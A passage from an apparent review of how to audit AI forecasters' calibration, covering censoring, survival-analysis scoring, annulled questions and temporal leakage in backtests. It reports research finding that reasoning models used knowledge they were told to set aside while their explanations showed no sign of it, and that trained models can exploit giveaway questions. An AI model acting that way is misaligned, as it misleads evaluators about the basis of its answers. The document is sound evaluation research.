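Even a complete record can produce the same illusion if the auditor groups questions by how long they took to resolve. Suppose all 1,000 ten-year questions now have answers. The 163 that resolved within five years are all Yes. Of the other 837, 137 are Yes, or 16%. The system correctly gave every question a 30% chance, but with this grouping its forecasts appear far too low for events in the near future and almost twice as high as they should be for distant ones.

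Hoga and Lehmann warn against grouping forecasts by "realized time-to-event". The group with short times will contain the events that came sooner than anyone could reasonably expect, and the other group will contain the late ones. A calibration curve for each forecast horizon is still useful, as long as the horizon is the scheduled one.

After filtering out the 35 events, Hoga and Lehmann compared how 202 human forecasters did on the two main kinds of question. Of the events that forecasters had given a 25% chance, 23.2% happened when the date was fixed and only 17.1% when the event could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience. Metaculus awards points when a question resolves, so a forecast of Yes can earn points early while a forecast of No has to wait, and a forecaster who cares more about early points gains by overstating the chance of Yes. A cognitive bias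 could produce some of the same pattern, though they note that forecasts erred in the other direction on a small set of questions with the wording reversed, as impatience would predict. Whatever the cause, forecasts of events that could happen early were too high, while surprisingly-early bias makes forecasts look too low, so the two errors would partly cancel in an audit that skipped the filter.

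The bias can also affect training. Lehmann points out that AI models that learn from a biased set of outcomes will forecast worse. A model trained to minimise its Brier score on the pooled two-year record would learn to forecast 34.5% where 30% is right. If its inputs included the deadlines, it would score even better on the training data by giving 100% to every ten-year question.

### Using the questions that are still open

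The filter discards the information that 931 of the ten-year events did not happen in the first two years. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events such as deaths or machine failures take to occur, has methods for using this kind of information. Statisticians call an observation censored when the follow-up ends before the event.

The simplest approach is to compare the number of Yes answers so far with the number the forecasts imply. The auditor calculates the implied number by adding up the forecast probability of each event happening by the audit date, for both open and resolved questions. With a constant hazard, the 1,000 ten-year forecasts imply 69 Yes answers after two years. If the forecast probabilities are right and the events are independent, the count would usually fall between about 53 and 85, so a count of 120 would be strong evidence that the forecasts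 were too low for this period.

But a ten-year probability does not determine how much of the risk falls in the first two years. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, the same 30% implies only about 14 Yes answers by then. A count of 69 would match a constant hazard but be about five times the count expected under a rising one. The system therefore needs to state probabilities for several dates when it makes the forecast, because an auditor who decides afterwards how the risk was spread over time can make almost any count look right.

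Metaculus questions about when AI milestones would arrive show how much this comparison matters. At one count there were 41 such questions, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven had resolved earlier than the crowd forecast, and five of those before the date by which the crowd had given only a 25% chance. Anyone looking at the seven alone would conclude that AI was advancing much faster than forecasters expected. The full set suggests otherwise:

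| Crowd's probability that the question would have resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The crowd's probabilities for the last 11 questions imply that about six to nine would resolve, but four did. If anything, the crowd expected these milestones too soon. The evidence for this is weak because the sample is small, progress on one milestone often goes with progress on others, and at least one of the five questions rated most likely to resolve arguably should have. The evidence that progress was faster than expected is even weaker, because it came from looking only at the questions that had resolved.

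### Questions that started at different times

Real records contain questions asked on different days, so the auditor has followed some for longer than others. Suppose a system made 1,000 forecasts two years ago and another 1,000 one year ago, each about whether an event would happen within two years of the forecast. Each event has a 10% chance of happening in the first year and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance in the second, so the system correctly forecast a 19% chance for each. Of the older questions, 190 have resolved Yes and 810 No. Of the newer ones, 100 have resolved Yes and 900 are still open. An auditor who scores every resolved question finds 290 Yes answers among 1,100, or 26%.

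The Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard tool for this situation, works through the follow-up period step by step. In the first year it uses all 2,000 questions, 90% of which pass the year without the event. In the second year it uses only the 900 older questions that were still open, and again 90% pass without the event. Multiplying the two percentages gives 81%, so the estimated chance of the event within two years is the correct 19%.

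*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes a check called KM calibration, which compares the Kaplan-Meier curve with the average of the forecast curves. This could miss errors that cancel, such as forecasts that are too high for some events and too low for others. Grouping the forecasts into bins can guard against this. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) uses a separate Kaplan-Meier estimate within each bin instead of counting events, because censoring makes the count incomplete.

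Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, developed error measures for censored data, and the best-known is a weighted Brier score. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the forecast probability that event i happens by horizon h, and let o<sub>i</sub> be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. G(t) is the share of questions that the auditor has been able to follow for at least a time t. Then:

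Weighted Brier score = (1/n) Σ w<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)²

The weight w<sub>i</sub> is 1/G(T<sub>i</sub>) if the event happened at time T<sub>i</sub>, before the horizon, and 1/G(h) if the question reached the horizon without the event. Questions that are still open and haven't reached the horizon get a weight of zero. In the example, all questions have been followed for one year and half of them for two. So each of the 200 Yes answers from a question's first year counts once, while the 90 Yes answers from a second year and the 810 No answers each count twice. The weights add up to 2,000, of which 380, or 19%, comes from Yes answers. The weighted Brier score is 0.154, the same as complete data would give, while the unweighted score of the resolved questions is 0.200.

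Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights for the evaluation of survival prediction*, state that the expected weighted score equals the expected score from complete data if G is known and if, given what is known about each case, the length of follow-up is unrelated to the time of the event. Medical researchers have to estimate G because patients drop out for many reasons, but a forecast auditor can calculate it from the dates of the questions. The second condition is harder to meet because older questions are used to represent newer ones, and they will represent them badly if the platform has recently turned to faster-moving subjects.

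Lehmann doubts that survival analysis fits forecasting data well, because its methods usually concern a population, such as patients with the same disease, while forecasts can be about completely unrelated events. This is a good objection to a Kaplan-Meier curve that pools coups with product launches, but a weaker one to the simple count, which compares each event with its own forecast curve.

### Scoring whole curves up to the audit date

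If a system gives a probability for every date, its forecasts can also be scored on the dates that have already passed. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster had the most information and used it correctly, while a second had the same information but expected failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only these gave the second forecaster the better score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better).

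Taggart and colleagues' remedy is to score every product, failed or not. For each moment up to the audit date, their method squares the difference between the forecast probability that the product would have failed by then and the outcome (1 if it had failed, 0 if not). It then sums these squares over time, which amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every date. With six months of data, this method ranked the correct forecaster first, with a score of 0.232 against 0.275. They also prove that it can soundly score forecasts of medians and other percentiles, but not of averages. An auditor should therefore ask an AI system for the date by which an event is 50% likely to happen, not for its expected date.

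The score rewards honest forecasts only up to the audit date, and later results can reverse a ranking. In the same simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less informed but correctly calibrated one at six months, scoring 0.380 against 0.440 (lower is better). At twelve months the less informed forecaster was ahead, with 0.920 against 0.943.

D-calibration (distribution calibration) tests the shape of the curves. When an event happens, the auditor records the probability its forecast curve had reached. If the curves are right, a tenth of the events should happen while their curves are between 0% and 10%, another tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* spreads each censored case over the tenths that remain possible. For example, if a curve has reached 75% and the event has not happened,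 the case adds 0.2 to the tenth between 70% and 80% and 0.4 to each of the two above it.

This makes the test very easy to pass when most cases are open, because it fills the empty tenths using the curves it is meant to check. In two of that paper's eight medical datasets, 84% and 86% of patients were censored. All six models passed on both, with p-values of at least 0.75, although three of them failed on nearly half or more of the datasets they could be run on. One of the two datasets had only 170 patients, but the other had 1,095.

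For a young record, a simple count of events is a better test than D-calibration. In the ten-year example, suppose 100 events have happened after two years instead of the 69 that the forecasts imply. The count is almost four standard errors too high, which is a serious discrepancy, but D-calibration with ten bins gives a p-value of about 0.34, so the system passes.

### No weighting reaches a horizon that no question has reached

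All of these methods use evidence from questions that ran longer to fill gaps in the follow-up of others. If no question has run for ten years, there is no evidence to fill the gap at ten years. In the weighted Brier score, G(10) is zero, so the weights require dividing by zero. The Kaplan-Meier curve stops at the longest follow-up.

After two years, the 69 Yes answers are equally compatible with a constant hazard that eventually produces 300 Yes answers, a hazard that immediately drops to zero, and a third year in which all the remaining events happen. The final frequency could therefore lie anywhere from 6.9% to 100%. A million questions of the same age would measure the first two years very precisely but leave that range almost unchanged. An auditor can narrow the range by assuming a constant hazard, but the result is then partly a test of that assumption.

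Current AI forecasters have no ten-year track record because the language models behind them are less than ten years old. Older human forecasts can show how quickly certain kinds of event tend to happen, but they cannot show whether an AI system's probabilities were right.

### Annulled and ambiguous questions

Annulment also permanently removes questions from the sample. Whether this distorts measured calibration depends on why the platform annuls them. Suppose a system correctly assigns a 30% probability to each of 1,000 events, and the platform annuls 80 of the questions, in line with Metaculus's historical rate. If the reasons are unrelated to the outcomes, such as a badly written source line, about 30% of the remaining questions will still resolve Yes. That share rises to 32.6% if all 80 would have resolved No, and falls to 23.9% if all 80 would have resolved Yes.

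Annulling a conditional forecast because its condition failed does not by itself bias the sample, since the forecast applied only if the condition was met.

Voiding questions can bias the sample when the event that voids a question also affects its answer. Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a product by the end of 2027, and the company goes bankrupt in 2026. No would be a sensible answer, since the product will not appear. But if the question was written on the assumption that the company would survive, a platform might annul it. Regularly annulling such questions would remove No answers and make the system's forecasts look too low. Annulling ambiguous questions may have a similar effect, because disputes are most likely when something close to the event has happened. Read strictly, many of these questions would resolve No, and the system may well have given them high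 probabilities.

The scheduled-date filter can't correct for this, since an annulled question may have been due long ago. The weighted Brier score can't either, because its second condition fails when follow-up ends as a result of what happened. The auditor needs a list of the annulled questions with each forecast and the date of and reason for the annulment. Someone who has not seen the forecasts can then judge which questions would have had a clear answer under a plain reading, and the auditor can return those to the sample.

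## How answers leak into tests on past events

In a backtest, a model makes forecasts as of a past date about events whose outcomes the tester already knows. A developer who changes a prompt or a search tool can find out the same day whether the forecasts improved, instead of waiting until next year. The result is meaningful only if the model does not have the answers. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, which can happen through the choice of questions, their wording, the search results or the model's training.

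Even a few leaks can badly distort measured calibration, because a system that has found the answer usually gives an extreme probability. Suppose a backtest has 1,000 two-answer questions. On 100 of them, the system has no leaked information and assigns 95% to an answer, but is right only 80 times, so it is overconfident by 15 points. On another 100, it finds the answer and assigns 95% to the correct side. The auditor sees 200 forecasts of 95%, of which 180 are right, and measures an overconfidence of only 5 points. The leaked questions are a tenth of the backtest but half of the 95% forecasts. In live use, where there are no leaks, the system's 95% forecasts are overconfident by the full 15 points.

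Leaks can also make a system look too cautious. If it gives 80% to answers that have partly leaked, and nearly all of them are right, a developer may push every forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Live forecasts, which get no help from leaks, would then be overconfident.

### Questions that give away their own answers

In 2021 someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a tester in 2025 picks this question because it has resolved, the answer must be No, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows it is 2025 can therefore answer No without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has resolved by early 2024, the answer must be Yes.

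This is the same surprisingly-early bias, but here the forecaster can exploit it. Halawi and colleagues built a 2024 dataset from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of them had resolved early in this way. The share was at least 10% in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark of questions resolved by August 2024.

These figures count the questions a model could answer by deduction, whether or not any model did. To deduce an answer, a model has to infer that it is in a backtest and roughly when the backtest is taking place. But a model trained on such questions could learn the pattern without any deduction. Its 99% forecasts on those questions would look perfectly calibrated, while an honest forecast of 30% for Sudan would look far too low. The remedy is to apply the scheduled-date filter to the day of the backtest.

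### Questions written from the news afterwards

Forecasting platforms do not produce enough good questions for large backtests, so some researchers give a language model news articles and have it write questions that somebody could, in principle, have asked before the events reported. One question, from a dataset by Dai and colleagues, is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this before the body was found, so the question's existence is strong evidence that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are this oddly specific, though they admit the judgement is subjective.

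To test how far a model could get on such clues alone, they also trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones, with no search and no way of knowing the outcomes. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, on a set balanced so that guessing would give 50%. On questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, it got up to 80% right. When they rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better prompts, the four-option figure fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate from guessing. The same kind of classifier scored only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, so most of the problem comes from how the questions were written.

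Generating questions from news also leaves some questions out. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and its answer would have been $0.

A calibration curve from such a dataset can rank worse forecasters above better ones. A one-in-a-thousand forecast for the Detroit body is sensible, but the dataset contains many similarly unlikely events that happened, so such low forecasts look badly miscalibrated. A model that has learned to answer 90% to any strangely specific question looks well calibrated. Some researchers add near-copies of the questions with the opposite answer, which balances the Yes and No answers but leaves questions that nobody would have asked in advance.

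### Search results from after the forecast date

When a system searches the web during a backtest, the tester usually relies on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this fails. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collected about 100 pages for each through Google with the filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

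| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer outright | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some of these pages had been updated since they were first published. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article on the same subject contained no later information, but a "related articles" box beside it described a launch in December 2023. Another page had a last-updated date of 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the dates printed on pages would not have caught it. Pages can also reveal an answer by what they omit. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran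 ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which gave the model the answer to a question about a war before 2024.

The rates per question depend on how many pages a forecaster reads, so one that reads ten will meet fewer leaks than one that reads a hundred. The ratings are also approximate, since the language model's ratings matched those of human raters on 76% of the 134 pages they checked. But a filter that lets later information into a third of all pages has clearly failed. The problem is worse for older questions, because their pages have had more time to be updated. About 46% of pages leaked for questions from 2021 and 2022, against 27% for those from 2025. Backtests over long horizons, which an auditor would most like to have, are therefore the most exposed to leaks.

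A leaked page affects a forecast only if the model uses it. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each model's written reasoning into claims, looked up when each claim became public and estimated how much it influenced the forecast. They had three models answer 827 questions that resolved after all three training cutoffs, so that nothing could leak from memory. Leaked claims accounted for under 1% of the estimated influence on the forecasts when the models had no search, and between 16.7% and 18.5% when they had date-filtered search.

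Leaked answers can make a model much more confident. El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Given only clean pages, the model had a median Brier score of 0.102, so a typical forecast gave the correct answer a probability of about 68%. Given only pages with major clues or the answer, it had a median of 0.014, or about 88% on the correct answer. These are the worst-affected questions, and a real backtest would mix leaked pages with clean ones, so the typical effect is smaller. But an auditor who saw only the second set of forecasts would conclude that the model was usually confident and accurate, even though its average score on clean pages was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% every time.

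Search rankings can also leak information about later events, even when every page returned is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got, near the top, an article on how the Electoral College works. The date had no special link to American elections until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. In both cases, a present-day search engine ranked highly the old facts that later turned out to matter. This steers the model towards the right possibilities without giving it the answer, so moderately confident forecasts come true more often than the evidence of the time could justify. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. Paleka and colleagues give only a handful of examples, some of which they describe as hypotheses. Using archives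 of pages saved at the time would keep out later text, but the bias would remain if a present-day search engine ranked those pages.

### Training cutoffs that are not firm

A tester can avoid search and use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, which is the date the developer gives for the end of its training data. Developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers, not to help testers separate events the model has seen from those it hasn't. The date may apply only to the main stage of training, with later stages using newer material, such as users' ratings of answers.

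Paleka and colleagues found a possible leak in a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model answered that it had no information about such a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October. A clearer leak came through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Anthropic's Claude had a cutoff of November 2024, but its system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a fact that bears on hundreds of questions about American policy.

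*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests in finance, notes that a vendor's statement of a model's cutoff date does not verify it. It adds that failing to get a fact out of a model does not show that the model lacks it, since a different prompt might succeed.

Still, stated cutoffs seem roughly right. *MemTrial* (2026) asked language models for past returns on asset classes, giving them only the date. Every model recalled returns from before its cutoff and hardly any from after it. Zhang and colleagues' result of under 1% without search also supports this. Leaving a few months' margin after the stated cutoff, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, probably removes most of the risk. Using only events after the model's release removes nearly all of it, provided the system prompt doesn't give away answers.

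Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff leaves few questions. The newest models have the latest cutoffs, so they have the fewest past events left to forecast, and all of those events are recent. A fair comparison of several models can only use events after the latest of their cutoffs.

### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date did not get around this shortage when Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tried it with GPT-4o in *The Memorization Problem*. They told the model to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in given quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. That last figure rests on very few quarters, but the model was plainly still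 using what it had learned after 2010.

Newer models do somewhat better but don't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 200 Metaculus questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and about 275 that had resolved after all of them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The two sets were about equally hard for the human crowd, whose early forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the models should have done about equally well on both if the instruction had worked. It closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. It worked much better for business questions (91% closed) than for geopolitics (33%), perhaps because the models' training data contains far more about elections and wars.

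The second set could also have been harder because its events were further away. For a model that obeyed the instruction, they were at least two years off, while those in the first set were at most 16 months off. But Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both. DeepSeek's lead on the late 2024 questions is hard to explain without leaked knowledge.

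Reading a model's reasoning doesn't expose the leak. Models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after the permitted date in 98.8% of cases, yet they kept a larger advantage on the questions they had seen than the other models did, 0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score when they answered directly. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models identical economic statistics under real and false dates. The models' forecasts sometimes differed widely, but their explanations gave no sign of later knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' method misses such leaks too, because it can only date claims that a model writes down.

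*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three models could suppress knowledge of later events when prompted to. They succeeded about 82.5% of the time when the question asked for a fact directly, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model told to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but the models tended to answer 2021, the year the Games were held after the pandemic delayed them. Forecasting questions are mostly of this second kind. Two reasoning models did much better on them, at roughly 50% and 70%, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The likely explanation is that this test counted any change of answer as success. A reasoning model can work out which answer the tester wants without forecasting as badly as a model that didn't know the outcome.

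Better prompts help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it. Even with the best prompt for each model, 29% to 41% of answers to the indirect questions were wrong. Asking the models to think step by step often lowered accuracy, and roughly halved GPT-4o's success rate.

Hiding names and dates may not prevent leaks either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company, numbers, places and dates from the transcript of an earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. In the *MemTrial* experiments, investment decisions that beat an equal split across assets in periods before a model's cutoff mostly did worse than that split in later periods, even with the dates hidden. Market changes between the periods could also have caused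 that drop.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that testing a model on events it has already seen cannot show whether it can forecast. A good forecast could come from skill or memory, and a bad one could come from lack of skill or a convincing imitation of ignorance. The problem applies equally to calibration, because a model that is pretending not to know the outcome has to make up its level of doubt. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the ratifications it was supposed not to know about and correctly answered 100%. Of the two answers described here, only its answer about an event after its cutoff is evidence of how it handles uncertainty. Asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it used the average rate of signings to estimate a 67% chance, and no country signed.

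### The 2024 claims of superhuman forecasting

These flaws drew wide attention in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a report by Phan and colleagues. Their system, which combined GPT-4o with web search, had a Brier score of 0.0934 in a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd.

The lead was tiny, and it depended on a final step that adjusted how extreme the system's probabilities were. Before that step the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts were not adjusted. Danny Halawi, who led the work on one of the datasets with giveaway questions, reported that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions, and he challenged the reliance on GPT-4o's stated cutoff. Researchers at the forecasting company FutureSearch also criticised the report and two other papers that claimed human-level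 results, mainly because of leaks. The system's searches could also have found the crowd's own forecasts, in which case matching the crowd would prove little.

Phan and colleagues' system ran a second check for leaks, which threw out articles with obvious later information. Paleka and colleagues reply that such a check misses some leaks and also creates a subtler bias. It throws out articles that were misleading at the time and later corrected, so the system never receives bad evidence that a forecaster on the day would have had to deal with.

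Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they describe inflated any published claim. El Lahib and colleagues have since shown that date-filtered search leaks on most questions, but they did not rerun the 2024 system, so their work does not show whether leaks produced its result. The system's lead was only 0.0018, however, so very little leakage would have been enough. If the system gave the right answer a probability of 70% on an ordinary question and a leaked page raised that to 95%, its score on that question would improve by 0.0875, and four such questions out of 177 would account for the whole lead.

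Humans led on ForecastBench and at Metaculus that summer, so those results didn't support the claim, although superforecasters and Pros are harder to beat than an ordinary crowd. The near-ties of 2026 come from newer systems, so they don't support the 2024 result either.

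## Measuring leakage and building cleaner tests on past events

A few leaked answers can reverse a ranking, so an auditor who relies on a backtest needs either an estimate of how much leakage improved the score or a test that keeps the answers out. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before its training cutoff with its scores on later questions. A drop at the cutoff counts as a sign of leakage.

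*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, without search tools, answered 69.2% of the questions correctly. Excluding questions that opened before its training cutoff lowered its accuracy to 52.7%. Leakage is the obvious explanation, but a model would also do better on a period that its training data cover well, even if the data contained none of the answers.

### Why the before-and-after check fails

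In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied the check to models that could not have seen the answers. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model with the human crowd in each. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, so the check would have flagged all four for leakage.

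This happens because a model's training data are more informative about the months just after they end than about later ones. This advantage is legitimate, but like leakage, it shrinks the further events are from the training cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot show how much leakage improved a model's score. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. If it would have scored 0.20 on the earlier questions without leakage, then leakage improved its score by 0.06. If it would still have scored 0.14 because it had better background knowledge of the earlier period, then leakage did not improve its score. If the earlier questions were harder and it would have scored 0.23 without leakage, then leakage improved its score by 0.09. The auditor would see the same forecasts and outcomes in all three cases.

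The proof assumes only that leakage never worsens the average score and that it stops at the cutoff. Under those assumptions, a measured score of 0.14 could have been anywhere from 0.14 to 1 (the worst possible) without leakage, so leakage could have improved it by anywhere from 0 to 0.86. Scoring a million more questions would measure the 0.14 more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because it may have offset harder questions before the cutoff.

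### What a partial leak is worth

To work out how much a leak helps, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Let p be the honest forecast, o the outcome (1 or 0) and w the share of the answer that leaks in. The model then forecasts (1 − w)p + wo. This differs from the outcome by (1 − w)(p − o), so the Brier score is (1 − w)²(p − o)². Subtracting it from the honest score gives:

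Improvement = (p − o)² − (1 − w)²(p − o)² = (p − o)² × w(2 − w)

Leakage lowers the Brier score by w(2 − w) times the honest score, where w is the share of the answer that leaks in. When w is 0.5, the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer, and when w is 0.3, it gets 51%. For example, a model that would give 60% without leakage to an event that happened would score 0.16. A w of 0.5 raises the forecast to 80% and improves the score to 0.04.

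The formula also implies that leaks improve the score most when the outcome was surprising. For an event that happened, a half leak improves the score by 0.48 if the honest forecast was 20%, but by less than 0.01 if it was 90%. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage distorts the overall score, since a few leaks on surprising outcomes can outweigh many on predictable ones.

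Leakage can improve a model's overall score while making its calibration look worse. Suppose a model without leakage gives 60% to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. It is perfectly calibrated, has no discrimination and gets a Brier score of 0.24. Now suppose leakage moves each forecast halfway to the outcome, so the model gives 80% to the 60 events that happened and 30% to the other 40. The Brier score improves to 0.06. But all the events at 80% happened and none of those at 30% did, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.06 and the model looks far too cautious.

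### Estimating leakage with outside information

The auditor needs more than the scores, and Zhang and Stadie show that adding either a reliable cutoff date or a second model is enough.

With a reliable cutoff date, the auditor can use regression discontinuity, plotting the scores by resolution date and looking for a jump at the cutoff. A model's general knowledge should fade gradually, so without leakage it should do about as well on questions that resolved the week before its cutoff as on those from the week after. Memorised outcomes can only come from before the cutoff, so if the Brier score suddenly gets worse there, the size of the jump estimates how much leakage had improved the scores just before it.

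That estimate covers only questions near the cutoff. Extending it to older questions requires an assumption about how the score would have continued without leakage, and this assumption failed on one set of programming problems that Zhang and Stadie tested. The jump can also understate the leak, because training data often cover the last weeks before a cutoff thinly and because some questions that officially resolve after the cutoff already had an obvious answer before it.

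The other method, difference-in-differences, needs a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose the audited model scores 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same questions. The clean model's change of 0.03 must come from recency and from differences between the questions. Subtracting it from the audited model's change of 0.06 leaves 0.03 as the estimated leakage, so the audited model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.17. Li and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024.

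The clean model's knowledge has to fade at the same rate as the audited model's, though the clean model can be less accurate overall. If it is so weak that it does about equally badly on every period, the auditor will mistake the normal fading of the audited model's knowledge for leakage. If its knowledge fades faster than the audited model's, the auditor can miss real leakage.

Both methods correct an average score. Correcting a calibration curve also requires knowing which forecasts leakage changed and by how much, and neither method provides that information.

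### A test with planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie tested their estimators on leaks they had planted. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on a further 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for only one copy, so both copies gained the same recent knowledge apart from the answers. For each of 988 questions, they randomly chose whether the copy given answers would get 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents with the answer.

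On questions without such documents, the two copies scored within 0.003 of each other. One document improved the leaky copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the improvement fairly well. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved and used it to predict the improvement for five groups of questions sorted by difficulty. The predictions were within the margin of error for four groups with 16 documents and for three groups with 64. They were too high for the hardest questions, where the model had absorbed less of the answer.

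The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the other, so the method detected the leak. But the leak had improved the scores by only 0.024 on average, less than half the measured jump. One reason is that the leaky copy learned to lean towards No in general, because 83% of the planted outcomes were No. This made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, which made the jump larger. A jump is therefore better evidence that a leak exists than of its size. The experiment covers only one model and a light form of extra training, so answers learned during a model's main training could have a different effect.

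### Leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. They found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. They also applied difference-in-differences, with GPT-5 as the clean model, to five models that scored better before the test date than after it. None showed significant leakage after the adjustment. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate for their main test model rose to 0.055, a false alarm expected from a weak control.

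These results rule out only large leaks. The smallest leak the tests could reliably detect was about 0.05 for the most sensitive test and about 0.11 for the least sensitive. In ForecastBench's first round, the superforecasters led the best model by 0.026, so every test could have missed a leak large enough to reverse that ranking.

One comparison did find a possible leak. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's later forecasts with forecasts stored by ForecastBench, which GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made on the same questions before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is decent evidence, since the advantage hardly changed over the months after the cutoff. But there were only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and shifts at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048. The comparison with the two later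 models put the shift at the cutoff at only 0.034, which was not significant.

The jump method also works on older models with well-documented contamination. Zhang and Stadie compared the share of dated programming problems that each older model solved with the share solved by models with 2025 cutoffs. Relative to those models, GPT-4o's share fell by 9 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model's share dropped significantly at any other date tested.

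### Archives that stop at the forecast date

A tester can freeze a collection of dated documents and let the agent search only those from before the forecast date, rather than estimate a leak afterwards. Nobody can edit the archived pages later, and the tester controls how the search tool ranks them. The model may still remember events from its training data, so the teams that built the environments below also tested models on events from after the models' training cutoffs.

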